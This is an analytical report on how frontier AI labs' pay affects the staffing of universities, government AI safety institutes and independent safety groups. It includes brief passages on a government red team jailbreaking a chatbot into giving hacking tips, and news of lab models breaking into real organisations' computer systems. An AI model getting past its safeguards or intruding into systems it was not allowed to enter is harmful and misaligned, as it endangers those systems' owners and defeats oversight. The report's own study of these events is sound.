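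Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, and Nathan Sanders think that the money damages science beyond the departures it causes. They argue that the companies' offers rest on an old belief in the software industry that one brilliant engineer is worth ten ordinary ones, and they cite research against it. One study of papers published between 1900 and 2011 found that larger teams consistently had more impact, and another found that Nobel laureates had worked in steadily larger teams over time. On this view, universities waste money by copying the companies, and should instead raise the pay of doctoral students and junior researchers, limit pay rises for their stars, and compete by offering intellectual freedom.

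The evidence on teams doesn't settle the matter, because a team may do better with a star in it. A reader of Schneier's blog compared this to football, a team sport in which clubs pay Cristiano Ronaldo a fortune because he makes the other players better. Schneier and Sanders themselves cite Google DeepMind, which employs many highly paid people, as an example of a well-run institution.

Their advice also depends on how much money researchers will give up for the freedom to publish. They report that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. But Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who moved to another university. An academic on $100,000 could expect about $163,000 in industry. A 20% cut for the freedom to publish would leave about $130,000, still well above her university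 salary. The gap is much wider among the best-paid 1%, who in 2021 earned about $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars.

Universities would have to offer something besides freedom to publish. Teaching, choice of research topic and tenure are worth a lot to some people, though Schneier and Sanders don't estimate how much. Their plan would probably help universities keep more junior researchers, whose pay would rise, but lose more star researchers. That could still be worthwhile for a university, but it would be bad for a small safety group that depends on a single star.

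Companies can answer that they do much of what universities do. Their share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32% over the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied. Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work at DeepMind. Labs also train people through fellowships, and the prospect of a lab salary draws students into the subject. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), applications to the University of Chicago's computer science PhD rose by about 12% in a few years, and the department set out to hire more professors to meet the demand.

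Industry employed more than two-thirds of AI researchers in 2019 but produced less than a third of the papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work also tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The number of applicants has risen by 12%, but that does a university little good if it can't find enough professors to supervise them, and companies are hiring those professors.

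### How independent are the academics who stay?

A professor who stays at a university may also work for a company. Of the 211 who took industry jobs or founded companies in Gofman and Jin's study, 70 kept a university post. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 more AI academics held a second job and earned a larger share of their income from it. Their figures are too low, because the Census records leave out most consulting fees. A professor whom OpenAI pays for one day a week can still criticise it, but she may risk losing that income.

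Other academics take research money from companies. Critics have worried about this for years. In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. The comparison gives a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether company money has changed what AI researchers conclude. That is much harder to study, because nobody can see the papers that researchers didn't write because of a grant.

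For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, about 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17 to find out why so few in the field do research with human subjects. Two interviewees, one of them an industry researcher, also brought up concerns about commercial influence on research, and three questioned the rigour or neutrality of what companies publish. A manager at a non-profit said that labs gain from making their models look robust, and that people believe them because they assume the labs have the best scientists.

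These are the views of a few volunteers, and they concern companies' own research more than academics who take company money. The interviews are more revealing about the effects of scarce funding. After losing a major grant, one researcher could not go ahead with a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Academics without outside money will tend to choose cheaper studies, and those who want to do expensive ones have a reason to approach a company.

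Universities don't guarantee freedom from pressure either. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser cared only about raising benchmark scores and achieving human-level AI. The student planned to include work on AI's effects on people while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Working with companies may also change what academics study. Houssard compared papers and code by academic teams, company teams and mixed teams, using a sample of about 9,000 papers from four areas of AI. Academic teams still wrote most of the papers, and their work differed clearly from the companies'. Mixed teams chose questions and methods closer to those of industry, and their papers and code were more successful. The comparison cannot show whether companies pulled academics towards their interests or picked academics who already shared them.

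Academics' dependence on companies for AI models is the hardest to escape. Academics can reproduce a colleague's experiment if they have the same data and equipment, but Chesterman and Loy point out that this is increasingly impossible with leading AI models because the companies keep the details secret. Taufer and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to give potential competitors access.

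Some companies release their models. Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, complained that the best way to learn about large language models had become reading papers by Chinese companies. Public institutions can also build their own models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre made Apertus, a language model whose code, weights and training data are all open. Schneier and Sanders present it as an example for others, but its makers did not try to match the frontier labs. Academics can use Apertus to study how training shapes a model's behaviour. To find out whether OpenAI's newest model would deceive its developers, they can question it as any customer can, but they need OpenAI's permission to look inside.

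## Have government AI institutes lost researchers to the labs?

Government AI institutes can test some models before public release, which few academics can do, but they compete for testers with the companies whose models they test. Most of the evidence on who leaves concerns senior staff, because their departures make the news. The senior staff who left Britain's AISI in 2025 and 2026 went to non-profits or other parts of government. At its American counterpart, now called CAISI, politics has done more visible damage than company offers.

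### From 14 researchers to 200 staff

In 2023 the British government told Parliament that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI), had 14 researchers and planned to hire more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. AISI later reported over 30 technical staff. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advert for a new director.

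AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, as Mint's *AI oversight* reported in September 2026. That is about £330,000 for each member of staff, and it has to cover computing power and all other expenses as well as salaries. An alignment researcher at Anthropic in London can earn a higher salary than that.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, makes AISI look richer than it is by comparing its £360 million in government money with the roughly $10 million that the American institute would receive that year. At £66 million a year, AISI's £360 million would last more than five years. Its annual budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times the American institute's.

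AISI has hired several people from the labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led governance work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that technical work close to policy lacked senior people even more than the rest of the field did. He had also grown uneasy about safety work at the labs, because it speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He asked many people whether he should move, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

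AISI has also recruited people at the start of their careers. Xander Davies, who leads its red team at 25, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips.

These recruits show that AISI can outcompete the labs for good researchers, but not how often it does, because someone who turns AISI down for Anthropic never appears on AISI's staff list. The New York Times called recruiting a challenge for the institute and reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to do a government "tour of duty".

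Joining a government institute can also mean giving up investments. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth has said the decision was expensive but right. A lab researcher who had to sell shares before joining would face a similar choice, and might have less other wealth than an investor.

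### Hiring under civil service rules

The civil service normally has to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time. Top AI researchers are used to starting a new job about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and can exempt some appointments from the rule.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a trial of Class Approvals, which let AISI hire a small number of people outside open competition if they filled agreed types of role and passed technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, then raised the limit on hires and offered the scheme to other public bodies.

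The Commission was describing its own success, but Peter Wallich, a former senior risk adviser at AISI, also says the scheme made hiring quicker. But in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he said that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and that long security checks can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. He also thinks name-blind recruitment can make specialists harder to spot, because a panel that doesn't know a candidate's name may not realise she wrote the paper everyone on the team uses.

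Irving found that the friction eased with time. He wrote that officials tended to give AISI more freedom when it got results by working differently from the rest of government. This may help explain how AISI kept growing under rules that still frustrated some of its staff.

### Where AISI's leavers went

AISI has had three directors in about three years, and neither of the two who left went to a lab. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in 2025 for a promotion within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute. Adam Beaumont, previously head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete became director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

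Beaumont was interim director for most of a year, and the salary may have made it harder to find a permanent director. AISI advertised the job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director could start on less than a Level 5 researcher, whose salary begins at £105,000. The government also expected the director to stay for at least three years, although the contract did not require it.

Irving's departure was probably a bigger loss for AISI. He left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*. By then he was spending only about a fifth of his time on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He spent the rest advising most of the institute's research teams, so many of them lost some of his help. He will continue to advise AISI, and in the post he asked other experienced research directors to apply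 for his job.

Irving's stated reason for leaving his job as AISI's chief scientist may not be the whole story, since people rarely complain about their pay in a farewell post. His next job is better evidence of why he left. He had led teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was moving to the Bay Area, so he could almost certainly have gone back to a lab for a much higher salary. Instead, he started a non-profit for alignment research, having come to think that independent groups can do more than he had assumed when he worked at a lab.

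Leung left her full-time job at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). From August 2025 she had divided her week between AISI and Downing Street, where she advised the prime minister on AI, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). She is now AISI's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

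Someone who leaves a government job for personal reasons may still join a lab later. Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the prime minister's adviser, also left for personal reasons, in July 2025. By September 2026 he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford was not on AISI's staff, and he may have left for the reasons he gave.

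Two less senior leavers also chose non-profits. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute in America, where he manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers. The fellows may later work at AISI or its rivals, so his move could increase the supply of researchers AISI can hire. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026, according to its announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

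AISI was describing de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its directors by the end of November, when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and political adviser who helped to set up the institute. Burnikell is a civil servant who previously led its technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Both know the institute well, but neither has Irving's years of research inside a frontier lab. That experience is valuable to an institute that has to guess what a company might have missed.

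### What the names leave out

None of the people named in this account as leaving AISI joined the labs, but they are a handful of people from an organisation of 200. If 15% of its technical staff left in a year, that would be at least 15 people, and few of them would announce it publicly. An engineer could easily have joined OpenAI without being noticed. According to Mint, AISI's staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, which may discourage leavers from explaining why they left.

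No turnover figures have been found in parliamentary answers or replies to freedom-of-information requests. DSIT refused a request for its staff numbers because it intended to publish them later, and even those would have covered the whole department, not just AISI. The most useful figures would be how many of AISI's technical staff leave for AI companies each year and how many arrive from them, which would show whether AISI gains or loses staff in the exchange.

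### Burnout

AISI can also lose people's work to sick leave. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary. Babel's *Співробітники провідних ШІ-компаній звільняються та йдуть на лікарняні*, a Ukrainian summary, added that they were receiving psychological help. Four other people told the Financial Times that tight deadlines for testing models were affecting staff.

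Those deadlines depend largely on when companies release their models. In April 2026 AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. If a company brings a launch forward by a week, AISI's testers have to run fewer tests or work longer days, which can wear them out.

The Financial Times' sources also described pressures that longer deadlines would not remove. The latest models particularly worried AISI's cybersecurity and biochemistry specialists, partly because the models could help create viruses that don't exist in nature. A former employee said that believing you are working on the most important problem in the world can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic.

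The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no precise number of people on leave, so it does not show that AISI is a worse place to work than a lab. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar strain, and some of their leading researchers have resigned over it. People who leave AISI to escape the stress would probably not escape it at a lab. Some may leave AI safety altogether, which would be worse for the field than a move between employers.

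Even temporary absences matter in a small team. If two of the five people who understand a biological test are ill when a new model arrives, the other three may not have time to check the model's answers by hand. Kommersant noted that people have to look for dangerous behaviour that automated tests miss, and that experienced testers are therefore hard to do without.

### What is holding AISI back?

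The best-supported explanations are personal reasons for the departures of Irving and Leung and workload for the sick leave. The evidence on pay is less direct. Low pay almost certainly puts some candidates off, since Anthropic pays far more for similar work, but we don't know how many candidates AISI loses this way or whether many of its staff have left because of pay.

AISI was advertising no technical roles in November 2026, whereas a shortage of candidates would normally leave vacancies. The institute may have filled its posts, run out of money for new ones, or paused hiring while its new leaders settled in. If it has no budget for more staff, raising salaries would not help much and could reduce the number of researchers it can afford. A 20% rise for 100 people earning £100,000 each would cost £2 million a year before pensions, enough to hire 20 more people at the old salary.

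### The American institute loses its directors

The US AI Safety Institute attracted well-known researchers early on. Its original leaders included Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety, according to BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute could evidently recruit strong people on government pay while the administration supported its work.

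Kelly resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, as THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reported. She later joined Anthropic, but she is a policy specialist and did not go there to do safety research. Her departure also left the international network of AI safety institutes without a chair, and in July 2025 its members elected Ilott, moving the chair from the United States to Britain.

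The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lost staff in 2025 as the new administration cut federal jobs. It is not clear how many of them worked on AI. The institute, which the administration had renamed CAISI, kept testing models. In September it reported in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that it had worked with AISI to find security problems in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies described the improvements they had made as a result.

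CAISI then had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns lost the job within days, after the White House learned that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director and still held both jobs in November.

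Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* noted that officials did not explain why Fall resigned. There is no evidence that a company made him an offer, or that he left because of the government's dispute with Anthropic. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had placed export controls on Anthropic in June, and Fall was reportedly negotiating with the company to restore access to its newest models.

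Fall left at a bad time for the institute. The same week, the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Two members of Congress also introduced the Frontier Act, which would require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would need people to judge whether each auditor was competent, and CAISI's staff would be an obvious choice.

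### The White House takes closer control

CAISI kept the same small budget when it became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. At the cap on most federal salaries, $10 million a year would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. AISI and its partners have awarded outside researchers £27 million (about $36 million) in grants for alignment alone.

The American institute also stopped publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Lobbying by the labs therefore seems an unlikely explanation for its small budget, though other labs may have pressed for something different in private.

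In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, CNA reported, citing the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against people still working there.

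A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Other supporters think that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. An institute might get a bigger budget and still be unable to tell the public that a popular model is dangerous.

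The halt in publishing may hurt recruitment more than the new reporting line. Researchers accept lower salaries for the freedom to publish, so an institute that publishes nothing needs another way to attract them. Some would still join to advise officials directly. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, but its researchers can publish some of their work under their own names.

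Politics explains the turnover at the top of the American institute better than company offers do. The White House removed Burns because of his past employer, and Kelly departed soon after the administration that appointed her left office. Fall's reasons remain unknown. CAISI's small budget limits how many researchers it can employ, but it doesn't explain why three directors left. Company offers could matter more for ordinary staff. The Associated Press reported that the institute had "experienced departures", without giving numbers or destinations.

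### The European Union

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the office enforces a law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The office needs technical staff who can tell whether a company's account of its model is accurate, and lawyers who can act if it isn't.

The European Commission has hired technical specialists for its AI Office as contract agents, who work for a limited period on a pay scale shared by all EU institutions. It also normally requires its staff to be EU citizens, which rules out many American and British researchers. The pay scale and the citizenship requirement probably both make technical posts harder to fill. Without figures on vacancies and departures, it's hard to say which matters more, or whether the labs have hired anyone away.

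The AI Office may also compete with other governments for researchers. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI, and Australia opened a new centre in 2026. A French specialist in model evaluation could work for the French government or the Commission, so a vacancy in Brussels isn't always due to a better offer from a company.

### Pay, money or political backing?

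AISI and its American counterpart both began in November 2023 to do similar work, so it is tempting to treat them as an experiment.

Pay limits explain less of the difference than one might expect. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000, or about $195,000, almost the same as the limit on most federal salaries in the United States. It grew to about 200 staff under that limit. The comparison is imperfect because American labs may pay more than their London offices, and AISI's flexible allowance may bring more of its staff close to the maximum.

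Money explains the difference in size more directly, since an institute with $10 million a year cannot employ 200 people. But governments set the institutes' budgets, so funding is hard to separate from political backing. Britain has increased AISI's funding and protected it from sudden policy changes. The American institute has had neither advantage since 2025.

AISI has kept the support of three prime ministers from two parties. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it, and Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Andy Burnham, who followed Starmer, has given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

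AISI has also moved closer to the centre of government. The official page *AI Security Institute* lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. So moving an institute closer to the country's leader does not by itself ruin it. It matters more whether the leader lets it keep its staff and publish their findings.

A better test is to compare the American institute with its own past. Federal salaries remained far below the labs' throughout, but the administration changed in January 2025. The institute had recruited respected researchers before then, but afterwards it lost its director, and in 2026 it lost two more and stopped publishing. This suggests that political backing matters a great deal, but labs also raised their offers to some AI researchers during 2025, so the institute might have found hiring harder under any president.

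If Congress raised CAISI's budget while the White House kept its present control, the results would help show what limits the institute's hiring of experienced researchers. If the institute filled its new posts with them, its budget was probably the main obstacle. If the posts stayed empty, low salaries or distrust of the White House would be likelier obstacles. Interviews with candidates who turned the jobs down could help distinguish between the two.

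Political backing also cannot guarantee that AISI keeps its researchers or its access to models. Irving and Leung both left while the institute had strong support from ministers. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, although a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the two were still working closely together and that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. If more companies withdraw early access, AISI will lose one of its few advantages over the labs and find it harder to keep its researchers.

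## Who moves between the labs and independent groups?

The non-profits that gained people from AISI also exchange researchers with the labs. The labs probably gain more, but the evidence is patchy. Fellowships track what their graduates do next, which gives some idea of how newcomers choose. Moves by experienced staff are known mainly from announcements and news stories, which miss most of them.

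### Where newcomers go

MATS Research runs the field's largest training programme, a 12-week fellowship under a mentor who may work at a lab, a non-profit or AISI. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied. According to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. Another 29% were doing alignment research on their own. Only one worked on capabilities, meaning making models more powerful.

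The survey does not show how many alumni had joined a lab, because safety staff at labs gave the same answer as people at non-profits. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, hoping to do useful alignment work, learn how a lab operates and build up savings. The survey counts that person as having gone into alignment, although the move took a doctoral student from a university to a lab.

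More than half of the alumni, about 85 people, did not reply. If one in ten of those who didn't had gone into capabilities work, the share for the whole group would be about 6% instead of 1.4%. In MATS's later career records, about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. A separate count of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships found about 30, or 4.5%, in lab jobs outside the safety teams, though the person counting judged the cases quickly. On any of these figures, most fellows who stay in AI work on safety, but it is much less clear how many of them do it for a lab.

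The figures from a later MATS survey can't be right, so they don't settle that question. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS published results by cohort for 106 of them. Combined, the cohort results show about 81% at a frontier lab and 95% at an AI safety organisation. Some people could count in both groups, but a summary on the same page gives 50% to 80% or more at safety non-profits and companies. The respondents also volunteered, and MATS warns that they were disproportionately its more successful alumni.

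MATS's recruiting material usually gives a simpler figure. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. According to another MATS announcement, both figures cover only people who graduated before 2025. The founders matter to the independent groups because MATS alumni started organisations such as Apollo Research, the evaluator that will work inside OpenAI. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo would not exist without the programme.

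Two years ago, getting into a lab was difficult. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who stayed on for extra months of research. Most hoped to join a frontier lab, but by December 2024 MATS could find no clear case of one who had. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD, 17% had no job, and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 18, so a couple of job offers would have changed the results noticeably.

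The labs have since grown quickly. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while FAR.AI, a non-profit that does similar research, was doubling. At those rates, two teams of 20 people would grow to 180 and 80 in two years.

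Anthropic also trains its own recruits. It says that more than 35% of the people who completed its fellowship for safety researchers went on to work full time on safety at the company, and that it supported many more to do so elsewhere. It doesn't say how many, or for which employers. Hiring managers put great weight on having worked with a candidate. A lab that supervises a fellow for months learns more about her than an evaluator could from interviews, and it can make an offer before other employers know how good she is.

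Fellowship data are also limited as evidence of movement between independent groups and labs, because most fellows were students or had jobs outside the field. When one of them joins Anthropic, a group loses a possible recruit rather than a member of staff, and only if the fellow would have accepted its offer.

### Senior people who joined the labs

Holden Karnofsky is the best-known person to move from the non-profit world to a lab. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the AI safety work done outside the labs. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his move is not typical of people who leave non-profits for higher pay at a lab.

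Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to join Anthropic, where his job is to help shape the character and values of its AI model, Claude.

Others came from research groups. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, before he joined Anthropic in 2023. He now leads alignment science there. Kyle Fish helped found Eleos AI, a small group that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and became Anthropic's first researcher on that subject in 2024.

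Three of these four do work at Anthropic that hardly exists elsewhere. Only the company can decide what its scaling policy requires or what values it trains Claude to have, and Hubinger's team can experiment on how the company's own models learn. Someone who wants to do such work has a reason to join a lab even if the pay is no better.

Independent groups, like the labs, recruit senior people from funders. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI risk for years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), moved to the evaluator METR around the start of 2026.

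A funder that loses a senior adviser may struggle to judge proposals, because few people can tell a promising alignment proposal from a hopeless one. It may leave money unspent or give it to groups with established reputations. Small groups with new ideas would then miss out on funding, even though none of their own staff had left.

### What a small group loses

A research group of 20 people, about the size of Apollo in 2025, might have four research leads who each supervise four others. If one lead joins a lab, a quarter of the junior staff lose their supervisor. The remaining three leads could take them on, but each would then supervise five or six people and have less time for research.

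Managers at the labs can supervise more people. Kidd mentioned an Anthropic manager with 18 direct reports and said that OpenAI managers may have 10 to 20. That probably works only when most of the staff need little help. He also thinks teams of 10 to 30 people most need researchers who can manage others, who are very hard to find because they must be good at both research and management. METR and Apollo are both in that size range.

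When a well-known researcher leaves a group, its juniors lose both a mentor and a source of references. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and mentors with more experience and time helped most. In the 2025 survey, 21 people credited MATS with getting them a reference from a mentor. A reference from a well-known researcher helps a junior get a job, so a group without such a researcher has less to offer recruits.

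A group may also lose funding when its leader leaves, because donors often back a person whose judgement they trust and may see the same grant as risky without her. An evaluator's reputation could suffer even more, because a lab deciding whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model has to trust the people who will do the testing.

Some of these losses are partial. Several of the most valued mentors in the 2024 survey worked at labs, so a researcher who joins Anthropic can still supervise newcomers through a fellowship. But she can't give her old group's staff the same daily help, and her new employer decides how much time she may spend on outsiders.

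Independent groups seldom publish accounts of how a departure hurt them, perhaps because funders and applicants would read them. MATS is an exception, and its account is encouraging. According to Kidd, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang started the programme, but Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and Warlop left soon afterwards. Kidd, one of about five participants in the pilot, took over with a colleague. MATS has since doubled in size every year.

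MATS survived the loss of both founders because someone who knew the programme was ready to run it. A group that does specialised research may have no such person. The example also suffers from survivorship bias, since leaders of groups that collapse after a founder leaves rarely discuss it on podcasts.

### Campaign groups

Labs are less likely to recruit from campaign groups, because they don't need many people who can organise a protest or recruit volunteers. A campaigner who understands legislation might suit a lab's policy team. But someone who joined PauseAI to stop the labs building more powerful models would have to change her mind before joining one, and the lab would have to trust her. Reports of labs hiring staff from PauseAI or ControlAI are hard to find.

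Legislators often hear from campaigners but rarely from someone who has trained the models in question, so people from the labs can help campaigners in a way that has little to do with their technical skills. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, while protesters called for a ban on AI models that can build their successors. In October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*.

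Campaign groups can benefit from an insider without hiring him, but an evaluator that wanted his knowledge of how labs train models would have to hire him and match his other offers.

### Resignations in protest

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI, within days of each other in February 2026. Hitzig's complaint was about ordinary commercial pressure rather than AI escaping human control. Explaining her resignation in a New York Times essay, she objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had created an "archive of human candor" by confiding their illnesses and relationship troubles. She feared that the company would use what it knew about people to influence them in ways nobody could yet understand, Scripps News reported.

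Sharma had led the Safeguards Research Team, which works on preventing misuse of Anthropic's models. His farewell letter was much less specific than Hitzig's essay and described no particular decision that had put people at risk. PC Gamer mocked the letter in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*.

News reports made the letter's criticism of Anthropic sound sharper than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported Sharma as claiming that Anthropic's safety team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most". The longer extract in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* shows that he was describing a struggle to live up to one's values, which he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society at large.

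Neither Sharma nor Hitzig joined an independent group when they resigned. Sharma planned to study poetry, and Hitzig wrote an essay arguing about advertising but did not announce a new safety job in it.

Coxon's resignation had a much greater effect on public debate. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in May 2026. At both companies he worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Mint reported that he had thought Anthropic more open about safety than OpenAI. He announced his departure on X on 8 September, accusing both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

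One researcher who quit Anthropic had worked on making its models more capable, so his departure did not reduce its safety staff. He had considered moving to a safety role there, but decided that even that would make him complicit in the AI race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure they faced, but did not call it fake.

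Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) described the response as faster and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier episodes. By 15 September, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had made the resignation its headline and credited it with pushing AI risk into public view.

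The timing must have helped. During the summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' computer systems, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had called for ways to slow down automated AI development. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose reaction Fortune also mentioned, has been working on a bill to pause AI development, though it's not clear how much of that work Coxon prompted. His post probably gave politicians a reason to talk about a worry they already had.

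The story also became harder to dismiss because two Anthropic researchers said much the same as Coxon and kept their jobs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both work on alignment, so they know more about it than Coxon does.

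Coxon now plans to work for a non-profit. In November he told the news agency AFP that he would ideally do safety research, but thought there was too little time and that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). If more people who leave the labs reach the same conclusion, their departures will benefit campaign groups rather than research groups.

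### From the labs to independent groups

Other departures brought independent groups people they could not easily have trained. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI for METR in September 2025. Wired reported three months later that he had warned his OpenAI colleagues that their economic research risked becoming advocacy for the company. At METR he can study AI's effects on work without needing OpenAI's permission to publish.

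Some former lab staff start their own groups. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. Kidd said a MATS alumnus was the lead author of one of its recent reports and another contributed, so the group also gives newcomers somewhere to work. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and later founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of the labs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is also a former OpenAI researcher.

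A founder may help independent research more than a researcher who joins an existing group, since she creates jobs for others. But she competes with existing groups for donors and for the few people who can supervise. Kidd thought in January 2026 that money for new groups was plentiful and good founders were scarce. If he is right, former lab staff with their own research agenda should have little trouble finding funding.

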